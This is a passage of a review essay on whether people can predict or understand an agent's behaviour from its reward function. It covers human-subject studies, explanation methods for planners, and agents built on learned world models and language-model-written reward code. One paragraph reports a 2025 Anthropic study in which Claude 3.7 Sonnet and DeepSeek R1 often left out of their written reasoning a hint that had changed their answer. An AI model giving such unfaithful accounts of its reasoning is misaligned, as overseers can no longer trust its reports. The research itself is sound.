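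Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although people preferred the English. All participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether training helped. Those who were more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

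### From rules to rewards

Logical rules divide plans into permitted and forbidden ones, and the agent may follow any permitted plan. A utility function ranks the plans, and the agent looks for the best. Suppose the designer of the capture-the-flag player replaces the rules with rewards. Blue earns 10 points the first time it is at the flag and 10 the first time it is at home, and loses 1 point for each step it takes. If the flag is five steps away, the totals are

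go to the flag and stop: 10 + 10 − 5 = 15

go to the flag and return: 10 + 10 − 10 = 10

The rules allowed blue to stop at the flag, and the reward function makes stopping there the best plan. Someone who reads the reward function can therefore make a more definite prediction, but has to add up the rewards and check that no other plan scores higher. Readers of either the rules or the reward function can go wrong by thinking of one sensible plan without checking for others. The 45% figure doesn't carry over to reward functions, because it partly reflects the three possible answers and the difficulty of considering every permitted plan.

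Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested reward functions more directly. They asked people without expertise in AI to judge what behaviour could result from either a goal or a reward function. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, while a reward function gives points for combinations of facts and actions. Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier, but participants interpreted the two equally well. They also wrote the two equally well, though they overwhelmingly preferred goals.

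This counts against the view that only specialists can use reward functions, but it doesn't show that people predict behaviour well, since they could be equally bad at it with both. The tasks were also deterministic, so a reader could compare plans by adding up the rewards along each one. In the small grid, where the robot can slip, even specialists made errors.

Rani and colleagues define a prediction as a judgment about whether a given behaviour is optimal, and the correct judgment can be odd. For example, if a reward function gives zero for everything, every behaviour is optimal, including standing still. A reader who assumes that the agent must be trying to achieve something would get this wrong.

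### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

A person may know what an agent values without being able to work out what it will do. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests that cover both kinds of knowledge:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes how the robot decides | Overlap with the true features and their order |
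| Feature selection | Picks features from a list and weights them | Overlap with the true features and their order |
| Preference | Picks the best of several routes | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Produces the route they think is best | Reward of that route compared with the best one |

The overlap is the number of statements that the person's answer and the true function have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the true order of three features is A, B, C, and someone answers A, C, B. Both orders put A above B and C, but they rank B and C differently. They share two of the four distinct ranking statements, so the overlap on rankings alone is 0.5.

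Sanneman and Shah first scored the demonstration test by dividing the shortfall in reward by the best route's reward and subtracting the result from 1. If the best route earns 10 and the person's route earns 6, the score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. This score depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. If every route earned 100 more, the same answer would score 0.96. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) fixed this by dividing the shortfall by the difference in reward between the best and worst routes. If the worst route earns −10 on the original scale, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, and adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it.

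A wrong prediction can still get a high corrected score when another plan is nearly as good as the best one. In the small grid, with a step reward of −0.04, the detour has an expected utility of 0.611 and the shortcut 0.591. If the worst available plan has an expected utility of −1, someone who predicts the shortcut gets 0.99 out of 1. But they get the robot's next move wrong and overestimate its risk of ending in the bad exit by a factor of about four.

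In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) used factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, and found that the measures fell into two groups, one about features and weights and the other about behaviour. Experiments by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah illustrate the difference. In the first, 51 people saw simplified maps of a grid where each square had its own reward. The maps merged the squares into between one and eight regions. People then ranked features of the reward function by importance and drew the best path.

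People did worse at both tasks when the map was less accurate, but accuracy mattered more for the ranking. Ranking scores had a correlation with the map's error of −0.83 on one grid and −0.97 on another, compared with −0.68 and −0.63 for path scores. In the second experiment, 47 people had to collect coloured samples, and the map of rewards was separate from the grid where they planned their route. More accurate maps still improved the rankings but had no significant effect on the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that having to transfer the rewards to another grid made planning harder. They also note that some people found the best path by luck, even when the map gave no useful information.

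### Ways of presenting a reward function

Sanneman and Shah also listed ways to present a reward function. A designer can show the function itself, only its most important features, or a version that merges several features into one. The designer can instead show behaviour, such as the best and worst routes or what the agent does in situations where a mistake would have serious consequences.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to present a reward function to people. As the number of features rose, people understood the function less well and reported a higher mental workload. Showing the function directly worked well whether it had few features or many. Merging features was the next best method, and it reduced the workload when the function was complex.

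People who are shown the function directly have an advantage in such comparisons if the tests include questions about features and weights, because they can repeat what they have just seen. A high combined score may therefore reflect memory more than prediction. Still, the effect of complexity should concern designers of real systems.

### Learning the objective from examples

People can also watch an agent and infer what it values. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this helps them predict its behaviour in new situations. Participants watched examples of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four paths they thought the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted for them if they were right and against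 them if they were wrong.

An example can mislead people if it shows only one side of a trade-off. Suppose a car's cost is the number of seconds it loses plus w times a score for how close it gets to another vehicle. It can merge ahead of that vehicle or behind it:

| | Cost of merging ahead | Cost of merging behind | Merges ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 2w | 3 + w | w is below 3 |
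| Situation 2 | 4w | 3 + w | w is below 1 |

If w is 2, the car merges ahead in the first situation and behind in the second. Someone who has seen only the first situation knows that w is below 3, and may conclude that the car always merges ahead. After also seeing the second, they know that w is between 1 and 3.

Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen one strategy in a type of situation, but not its opposite, did worse on the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. The choice of examples mattered, but their number made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03). In theory, a single well-chosen example was enough to rule out every incorrect set of weights, because each would have produced a slightly different path. But people cannot see such small differences, and they did better with examples chosen for a learner who confuses similar paths (p = 0.025).

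Even these examples were not significantly better than random ones (p = 0.23). They became better when Huang and colleagues made sure the examples covered every driving strategy, but that result is weak because the p-value was 0.049 and there were several comparisons.

No group read the car's reward function, so the experiment cannot show whether examples prepare people better than reading does. Reading might not be enough, though, because the weights are easy to misinterpret. Huang and colleagues chose them for a car that was not overly cautious about other cars. But the weight on closeness to the other vehicle was −64, while the other four were between −0.1 and −1, so a reader might expect an extremely cautious car. The closeness score falls rapidly with distance, so a reader can't tell from the size of its weight alone how much room the car will leave.

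### Language models as readers

Language models can now infer readable code from behaviour. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues had a language model propose reward functions as programs, and improved them by evolutionary search until they fitted an expert's behaviour. The method recovered accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid-world tasks and tasks on a phone, and agents trained on these rewards performed well. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write a program that describes an agent's behaviour directly, without assuming that the agent maximizes a reward.

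Neither method tests whether a model can read a planner's reward code and predict what the planner will do. Such a test would have to distinguish predicting behaviour by reading the code from calculating it by running a program. A language model that can run programs could write a solver for a small grid and look up the answer. With a simulation as slow as the forest one, it might have to rely on reading, as a person does. People who inspect reward code recovered by a method like GRACE also have to predict behaviour from it, and they may understand each line without being able to foresee the best policy.

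### Why people might do badly

Translating the rules into English didn't significantly raise accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment, so unfamiliar notation alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. The English version still had conditions nested inside other conditions. A version that explained what the rules permit, with examples, might have helped more, and Siu and colleagues recommend testing this.

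Inexperience explains somewhat more. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter in which years of experience with formal methods predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. But many specialists write rules and rarely have to check what those rules allow, and the confidence of the 13 familiar participants suggests that these participants didn't know when they were wrong. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that experts especially need to be able to inspect and revise an agent's behaviour easily. Testing only beginners wouldn't show whether experts can do so.

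People's errors probably come mostly from the difficulty of the task. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether one given sequence of events obeyed a rule. Those people were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, who had to consider every possible plan. But the earlier participants also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, so the results aren't directly comparable. Predicting an optimal policy is also harder than scoring a single route, because the reader has to find the route first. If difficulty is the main reason for the errors, clearer notation will help less than a tool that finds surprising plans and shows them to the reader.

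### What a decisive test would measure

A better experiment would measure how much reading the reward function improves on what people would guess without it. Most people expect a delivery robot to head for its destination, whatever its rewards are. Suppose people who see only the map predict 60% of a robot's moves, and people who also read the function predict 65%. Reading the function then adds 5 points, though 65% might look good by itself. A third group could watch examples instead of reading the function, and a fourth could do both, which would answer the question that Huang and colleagues left open.

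The test should also include pairs of functions that differ in only one number. In the small grid, raising the step penalty from 0.04 to 0.05 changed the robot's policy, but raising it from 0.09 to 0.45 did not. A reader who understands how the function works in that grid would know which increase changes the policy. A reader who knows only that a higher penalty makes the robot hurry would probably expect the larger increase to have the larger effect.

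Participants should predict the agent's actions and the chance of serious outcomes, such as crashes, and state their confidence. The regret-based score could then show how serious a wrong prediction was by the utility function's own standard, without hiding that it was wrong. Participants should include engineers who work on such systems, and they should have enough time and their usual tools. If those tools include a solver, the engineers can compute what the agent does in any situation they describe, so the experiment should measure whether they think of the situations where the agent goes wrong.

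## Can a planner explain its choices in terms of its reward function?

People who read a reward function often fail to foresee the best policy. A planner could explain its choices once it has computed them, but it would have to do more than quote the function. At (3,1) in the small grid, with a step reward of −0.04, the robot goes left. Moving up would also earn −0.04, so the step reward doesn't explain the choice. The robot goes left because the expected total of all later rewards is 0.611 if it goes left and 0.593 if it goes up. (Hahsler's figures were both 0.04 higher, which doesn't affect the comparison.) A useful explanation has to show which future events account for the difference between the two moves.

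### Advice for doctors and computer operators

*An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* reports that in a 1981 study by Teach and Shortliffe, physicians' most prominent requirement for a medical expert system was that it could explain its advice. Decision analysis made this difficult because its reasons are sums of probabilities times utilities. According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, advice systems based on decision analysis relied on the assumption that reviewing the model and its numbers would persuade a doctor.

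Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, describe a program that explains advice without quoting the numbers. It searches a decision tree for the differences that give one branch a higher expected utility than another, whether in the branches' structure or in their matching probabilities or utilities. It then selects the most important differences, builds an argument from them, and turns the argument into English.

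The treatment table from the first section shows what such an argument might contain. At an 8% probability of disease, treating was the better choice because the expected benefit to sick patients (0.08 × 80 = 6.4) exceeded the expected harm to healthy ones (0.92 × 5 = 4.6). In words, the disease is unlikely, but leaving it untreated would be much worse than treating a healthy patient.

That sentence would be just as true if the probability were 5%, but the same utilities would then favour not treating. A doctor who reads it learns what the advice depends on, but cannot tell from it whether the advice is justified.

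In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) proposed a program called UTIL to explain choices made with additive utility functions. To find out how people justify such choices, Klein interviewed twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre. Each ranked five ways of dealing with a large file that was waiting for a broken printer, then explained why one was better than another. The operators mentioned only the attributes on which the two options differed. For example, one gave "cost" as the reason that waiting was better than installing a new printer.

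UTIL was meant to work in the same way. In the earlier choice of cars, the Accord beats the Cavalier under the buyer's swing weights by 0.40 on performance, 0.32 on style and 0.20 on fuel economy, and loses by 0.08 on price. If the buyer asked why the program had not picked the Cavalier, it could report that the Cavalier is slightly cheaper but the Accord is much better on performance and style. The buyer could then ask for more detail about either attribute, or correct a weight that seemed wrong.

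A single choice made with an additive utility function is fairly easy to explain this way, because the attributes of each option are known. In an MDP, each action leads to many possible futures, which the program first has to summarize.

### Just enough expected outcomes

In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) summarize the future by how often the agent can expect to reach each rewarded outcome. A policy's value is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to its outcome.

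Their program explains an action by listing some of the terms in this sum. It adds the most important terms first and stops when the list is sufficient to prove that the action is best. To test this, it assumes that every outcome left off the list would earn the lowest possible reward. If the total is still higher than the value of every other action, the list is long enough.

Suppose a student gets 100 points for completing six elective courses and 40 for covering three subject areas, and nothing for failing to do so. The program recommends taking pair A next term:

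| | Chance of completing six courses | Chance of covering three areas | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 86% | 75% | 86 + 30 = 116 |
| Pair B | 50% | 80% | 50 + 32 = 82 |

If B is the best alternative, the program needs to mention only the chance of completing six courses. That term contributes 86 points, which exceeds B's 82 even if the student gets nothing for subject areas. If the chance of completing six courses with B were 78%, B would be worth 110 points and the program would need to mention both terms. Explanations therefore get longer when the choice is closer.

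Khan and colleagues built a course adviser for the University of Waterloo, using the records of 14,000 students to estimate grades. One term was enough to explain the advice in 134 of 182 starting situations, and two were enough in the rest. They also applied their method to a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, with explanations meant for a carer. Between two and six of a possible 19 terms were enough in all 382 situations they tried with that system.

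The program inserts the terms into fixed sentences that can be hard to interpret. One explanation gave the chance of completing six courses as "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses this wording whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but less than twice the next highest. A student comparing A and B would read the same words and not learn that the figures were 86% and 50%, or that B was slightly better for covering subject areas.

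Discounting makes the handwashing explanations even harder to understand. In one of them, part of the reason given for doing nothing was that this would lead to a state without a prompt about 12.71 times. The problem has 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, so a state that occurred at every step would count as only 19.9 visits. A carer could easily mistake 12.71 for a number of steps. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that users may need to be told about the discounting.

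In a test of the course adviser, 37 computer science students each read three of its explanations and two by human advisers. In the 111 responses to the program's explanations, students called the explanation understandable without further information 59% of the time and said it added something useful for the decision 71% of the time. They initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds about nine.

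The students did not want the program to replace their advisers. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% chose both together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone. Many also wanted to ask why the program preferred its recommendation to a choice of their own. Khan and colleagues later made this possible by showing the same terms for both actions.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

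Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start with a comparison between two actions. They divide the reward function into types, such as fuel and safety, and have the agent estimate the expected future total of each type separately. The differences between the two actions then show what the agent would gain and lose by choosing one over the other. For the robot at (3,1), assuming it follows its best policy after the first move, they are:

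| Type of reward | Left | Up | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the +1 exit | 0.974 | 0.887 | +0.0875 |
| Reaching the −1 exit | −0.026 | −0.113 | +0.0875 |
| Steps | −0.337 | −0.181 | −0.156 |
| Total | 0.611 | 0.593 | +0.019 |

The robot goes left because the lower risk of ending in the wrong exit slightly outweighs the extra steps. This explanation is much more informative than the reward function or the two totals.

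When there are many types of reward, the full list of an action's advantages and disadvantages can be too long to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. They then add the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every advantage in the first set is needed.

Suppose a spacecraft is landing and has to choose between firing its main engine and doing nothing. Firing the engine has these advantages and disadvantages:

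| Speed | Distance from the pad | Avoiding a crash | Fuel | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | +6 | +2 | −8 | −2 |

The disadvantages add up to 10. The advantage in speed is only 7, but speed and distance together come to 13. Distance is needed because the disadvantage in fuel alone is larger than 7. The explanation is therefore that better speed and distance outweigh the disadvantage in fuel, with no mention of the angle or the risk of a crash.

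Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on a simulated lander and were surprised to find that speed and distance largely determined what the agents did near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most. Both were shaping rewards. If they had the harmless form that Ng and colleagues identified, accurate estimates of them would be the same for every action. A large difference between actions means that the shaping has another form or that the estimates are wrong.

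The estimates have to describe what the agent will actually do. An older learning method, HRA, estimates each type of reward as if all later choices would serve that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept driving into a wall. The separate estimates showed that it expected to collect some gold as well after every move except taking the treasure. HRA had calculated the gold estimate as if the agent would go to the gold, which it never did. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that a different method, which updates the estimate for every type using the action that is best overall, learns the correct values when the agent can store a separate value for every state and action.

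*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations on 124 people without training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw bars for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. Another saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

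At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Those who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The explanations were less helpful for prediction. Before each of the 14 decisions, participants guessed what the agent would attack, and they saw any explanation only afterwards. No group got better with practice. When the agent ignored both the strongest and the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing. In three other decisions, the group given both explanations predicted worst and the group given neither predicted best. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three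 groups combined.

This resembles Sanneman's finding that knowing an agent's weights and predicting its behaviour are separate skills. The bars explained one decision at a time, and participants had to work out how the next one would differ. *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combined the bars with a summary of the agent's behaviour in selected situations, and found significant benefits from both.

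### Comparing a plan with its rivals

A planner can also explain a whole plan by comparing it with alternatives it rejected. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a delivery robot that tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. For each of these attributes, the planner looks for plans that do better on it by some minimum amount, and picks the one that does least harm to the others. It considers only plans on the Pareto frontier, so each alternative must be worse on at least one other attribute. The robot then describes what the alternative would gain and lose, and states that the gain is not worth the loss.

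Suppose the robot's plan takes 10 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and a rival takes 5 minutes with 0.6. The robot counts each collision as equal to 20 minutes:

chosen plan: 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14

rival: 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 17

The explanation shows the user that the robot chose 5 more minutes over 0.4 more collisions, so it must treat a collision as worse than 5/0.4 = 12.5 minutes of delay. For a user who considers a collision as bad as 10 minutes of delay, the rival plan totals 11 minutes and the chosen plan 12. That user can see that the robot has the wrong priorities without knowing that its weight is 20.

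If the minimum improvement is tiny, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen plan, and the user learns little from comparing them.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method online with 99 people, not counting seven excluded for invalid answers. Each participant received a list of costs in dollars, for example $1 per second of travel, and judged whether three of the robot's plans were the best available at those costs. About half were, and the rest came from a robot with different weights. All participants saw each plan on a map, along with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three rival plans with explanations.

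The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are not the same as probabilities. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model gives these chances of being correct:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has the participant's weights | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different weights | 44% | 75% |

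People who saw only the robot's plan accepted most of the plans they should have rejected. Many of them could learn that a better plan existed only by finding it on the map themselves. Much of the explanations' benefit may therefore come from showing people another plan with its figures. Comparing the explanations with a plain list of alternative plans would show whether the stated reasons also help.

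In this method, the planner chooses the rivals, which may not include the plan a user had in mind. In *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, Garlan (2021) described work in progress on letting users propose alternatives. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web tool that does this for problems where some quantities, such as battery charge, change continuously. The user selects a question, and the tool changes the planning problem to fit it, plans again and shows the two plans side by side. If someone asked why the robot at (3,1) did not go up, such a tool could require the robot to go up and report that its expected total falls from 0.611 to 0.593. If the total rose instead, that would reveal a planner failure.

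### Better judgment or more trust?

Klein said that explaining a choice serves to convince the user that it is right and to reveal which parts of the model need repair. These purposes conflict when the utility function is wrong, because a convincing explanation can make the user accept a bad choice. An experiment must include some bad choices to show whether explanations do more to convince users or to reveal faults in the model.

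The course-advising study did not include deliberately bad recommendations. The explanations persuaded students in nine of 26 cases, but nobody checked whether the students were right to change their minds. In most of the other 17 cases, students still disagreed because of something the model left out, such as their interests or career plans. Their objections identified a real gap in the reward function. But the students had disagreed before they read the explanations, so they probably didn't need the explanations to find the gap.

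Sukkerd and colleagues included robots with the wrong weights, and their results are the best evidence that explanations can expose an error in a reward function. Even with explanations, though, about a quarter of the judgments on these robots would be wrong. The explanations also made people more confident, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People were about as confident when the robot had the wrong weights as when it had the right ones, so their confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes.

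The test also made errors easier to find than usual. Participants had exact dollar costs and a calculator, so they could add up the cost of each plan. Real users would have to rely on rough preferences, which may change with the question, as the elicitation experiments showed.

In the strategy game, the agent's estimates wrongly included a penalty for later attacks on its own side. It had sometimes made such attacks at random during training, but now did so only when it had no other option. Eight participants noticed the problem. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were a small share of the people who had, perhaps one in eight if the groups were about the same size. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that such explanations may help laypeople understand how rewards affect decisions, but that people need more than this before they can act on them.

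Developers may benefit more. Besides finding that shaping rewards dominated, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained with HRA predicted large positive totals from rewards that could only be negative. They traced this error to the program that adjusted the agent's neural network. A single total for all the rewards would have hidden it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* likewise uses separate estimates to help designers diagnose problems between one version of an agent and the next. In both cases, researchers examined their own agents, so the results don't show how often other developers would find such errors or how many they would miss.

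Whether persuasion is desirable also depends on whose utility function the explanation uses. Carenini and Moore's *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument Effectiveness* (2001) tested a program that writes arguments based on an additive model of the reader's own preferences. If the model is accurate, a persuaded reader has been reminded of what they value. Carenini's *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments* argues that "effective persuasion" can mean different things in different situations.

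A planner can also use explanations to correct a person. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system called RARE, in which a robot explains the reward function of a shared task to a human partner who has misunderstood it. Experiments with people showed that this can work, but it assumes that the robot has the right function. If the partner is right and the robot is wrong, the explanation passes the robot's mistake on to the partner.

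### Forecasts, categories and omissions

Every explanation described so far is based on the predictions of the agent's model, which can be wrong. The robot at (3,1) goes left because, according to its model, moving up carries an 11% risk of ending in the −1 exit. If someone has since repaired its motors so that they never slip, that risk no longer exists, but the table of advantages would look the same because it is calculated from a model that still assumes slipping. Some of the Waterloo students seem to have had this problem in mind when they asked how many student records the course adviser had used.

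The table also leaves out slipping, although the robot would go up if its motors were reliable. Slipping is part of the transition probabilities, which a list of rewards doesn't include. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* gets around this by treating the parts of an MDP as variables in a causal model, so an explanation can name a state feature or a transition probability as the cause of a decision. *Causal State Distillation For Explainable Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar criticism of reward decomposition for agents with neural networks, because the types of reward don't show what caused the network's estimates.

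An explanation also changes with the way the designer groups the rewards. In the table for (3,1), the robot has two advantages and needs both to outweigh the extra steps. If the designer combines the two exits into one type, it has a single advantage of 0.175. This is a harmless difference, but another grouping is misleading. Suppose the designer puts the −1 exit and the steps together under "penalties":

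| Type of reward | Left | Up | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the +1 exit | 0.974 | 0.887 | +0.0875 |
| Penalties | −0.363 | −0.294 | −0.069 |

The robot takes the detour largely to avoid the −1 exit, but it now seems to accept more penalties to reach the +1 exit. Its behaviour is the same, and every number in the table is correct.

Omitted attributes are harder to deal with. If the delivery robot's function did not include intrusiveness, the planner would never look for a less intrusive alternative. The explanation would compare routes by time and collisions and leave out the fact that the chosen route runs through private offices. A user might still notice this on the map. In the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, the robots with different weights had all the right attributes, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people notice a missing one.

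### Timing, language models and faithfulness

Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that an expected total does not show when the rewards arrive. The office robot's coffee delivery, worth 10 and three steps away, had a discounted value of 7.29. A 90% chance of making the delivery in two steps has the same value, since 0.9 × 0.9² × 10 is also 7.29. The paper's method explains an action by the outcomes expected at each future step, which would distinguish the slow but certain delivery from the faster, riskier one.

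More explanation methods describe expected outcomes as future states than as future rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that describe states and 10 that describe rewards. States may be easier for a user to picture, but the user then has to work out why the agent would prefer them.

Language models can replace the fixed sentences of earlier programs. In TalkToAgent, which Haechang Kim and colleagues published in 2025, language models interpret a user's question, choose a suitable explanation method, run it and describe the result. With a system like this, a student could use ordinary words to ask Khan and colleagues' course adviser about a different pair of courses, and a carer could ask what "12.71 times" means.

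A fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A language model's account of its own reasoning is hard to check, but its account of a planner's decision can be compared with the planner's figures.

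This allows more direct tests. A program can check every number and comparison in the explanation against the planner's estimates. It can also change the reward function, solve the problem again and see whether the explanation changes as it should. For example, if the step reward in the grid goes from −0.04 to −0.05, the robot at (3,1) goes up, and the explanation should now be that the saving in steps outweighs the greater risk. If the reward goes from −0.04 to −0.03 instead, the robot still goes left, but the disadvantage in steps shrinks from 0.156 to 0.117. Neither advantage in the table is yet large enough to outweigh that alone, so the explanation should give the same two reasons with a different figure for the steps. A language model that had only learned that robots avoid danger could pass the −0.03 test by luck if it left out the figures, but it would fail the −0.05 test.

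## Does a readable utility function still govern behaviour when other parts of the agent are learned?

A person wrote both the reward function and the world model for the robot in the small grid. Many newer agents keep a written objective but learn other parts. Some plan with a world model learned from data, and others train on reward code that a language model wrote. Sometimes a language model makes the decisions, and the utility function is a few lines in its prompt. A person can still read the objective in all these designs, but it determines a different part of the behaviour in each.

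### A written cost and a learned world model

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. An agent that has learned one can simulate many sequences of actions and pick the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. As with any agent that plans at every step, a change to the cost function affects its behaviour at once. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that designers can therefore extend the objective at decision time, for example by giving more weight to the worst predicted outcomes.

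This design can fail when a plan's predicted cost is low only because the prediction is wrong. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube on a target, and the cost is the cube's final distance from it. The world model predicts the results of 999 out of 1,000 plans exactly, and the best of these leaves the cube 2 cm away. In the last plan, the gripper misses and the cube stays 30 cm away, but the model predicts a perfect placement. The planner picks that plan, even though the cost function is correct. Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the errors are in the predictions instead of the utilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with a low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order.

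Something very like the cube example happened in an experiment. The researchers behind *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner inside a fixed world model to move a simulated cube with a robot arm. When they looked at the failures, they found that one world model, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the grasp had missed. A better search could not fix this. They therefore recorded the planner's failures, trained the world model further on those recordings, and retrained the planner. They did the same with a second world model, PLDM:

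| World model and task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, easy | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| LeWM, hard | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, easy | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM, hard | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The remedy corrected the predictions, not the objective. The researchers still can't say when exploitation will return.

Other groups limit the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) considers only actions close to those of an existing policy, which makes exploitation rarer but doesn't eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) improved control with the same world models by changing how the agent generates and evaluates plans. A poor search may also cause some failures that seem to come from the world model, and *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) bounds how much the planner adds.

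In these agents, the written cost function determines which of two predicted outcomes the agent prefers. To predict the agent's actions, a reader also has to know what the learned model predicts, including its errors.

### LeCun's plan for safe agents

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022 that general-purpose agents should work this way. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an architecture of six modules, including a world model, a cost, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task. Part of the cost is fixed by design, and a trained "critic" predicts its future value. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2024) lists systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" among his aims. The hope is that an agent that acts only by minimizing its cost won't choose a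 plan it expects to violate a safety term.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* agrees that explicit planning with a purely predictive model would make such an agent much easier to interpret. But it objects that LeCun doesn't specify the safety terms or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. Suppose the cost is

w₁ × (distance from the goal) + w₂ × (danger to people)

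and the configurator, a trained network, sets both weights for each task. Anyone can read the formula, but if the network sets w₂ close to zero for some unusual task, the safety term does nothing. LeCun suggests that the configurator might control only a few such weights, which would make the agent easier to predict. Critics also doubt that anyone knows how to write a fixed cost that would make an agent kind. A low battery is easy to penalize with a formula, but cruelty is not.

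The latest implementations don't settle this argument. *CriticJEPA* lists several of them, including V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, which plan towards a goal given as an image. The cost is usually the distance between the network's representations of the goal image and the predicted result. This takes one readable line of code, but the distance depends on representations the network learned. If it represents a cup beside a shelf almost the same way as a cup on the shelf, the two outcomes have almost the same cost. This cost also has no safety terms, so these systems test LeCun's ideas about planning but not his claim about safety.

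A related proposal would check plans against a written specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which has to prove that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write the specification. It seems feasible for a narrow task, such as requiring that a robot arm never exceed a certain speed when a person is within reach. Sceptics reply that many serious harms, such as manipulating someone, have no agreed definition that a verifier could use. The proof also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model attaches missed cubes to the arm, a verifier could approve a plan that fails.

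### Reward code written by language models

In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots as code. The system trained a policy with each of several candidate functions, measured how well the policies did the task, and had GPT-4 improve the best candidate. The resulting reward functions matched or beat human-written ones on all tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another.

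The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists readable code as an advantage of this approach. But most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and its developers say that some may run counter to human intuition. Like rewards that designers tune by trial and error, these functions suit a particular learning program. The task score used to select among them is probably a better guide to the resulting behaviour, because a reward function is kept only if the policy trained on it scores well. However, the score can't predict side effects that it doesn't measure.

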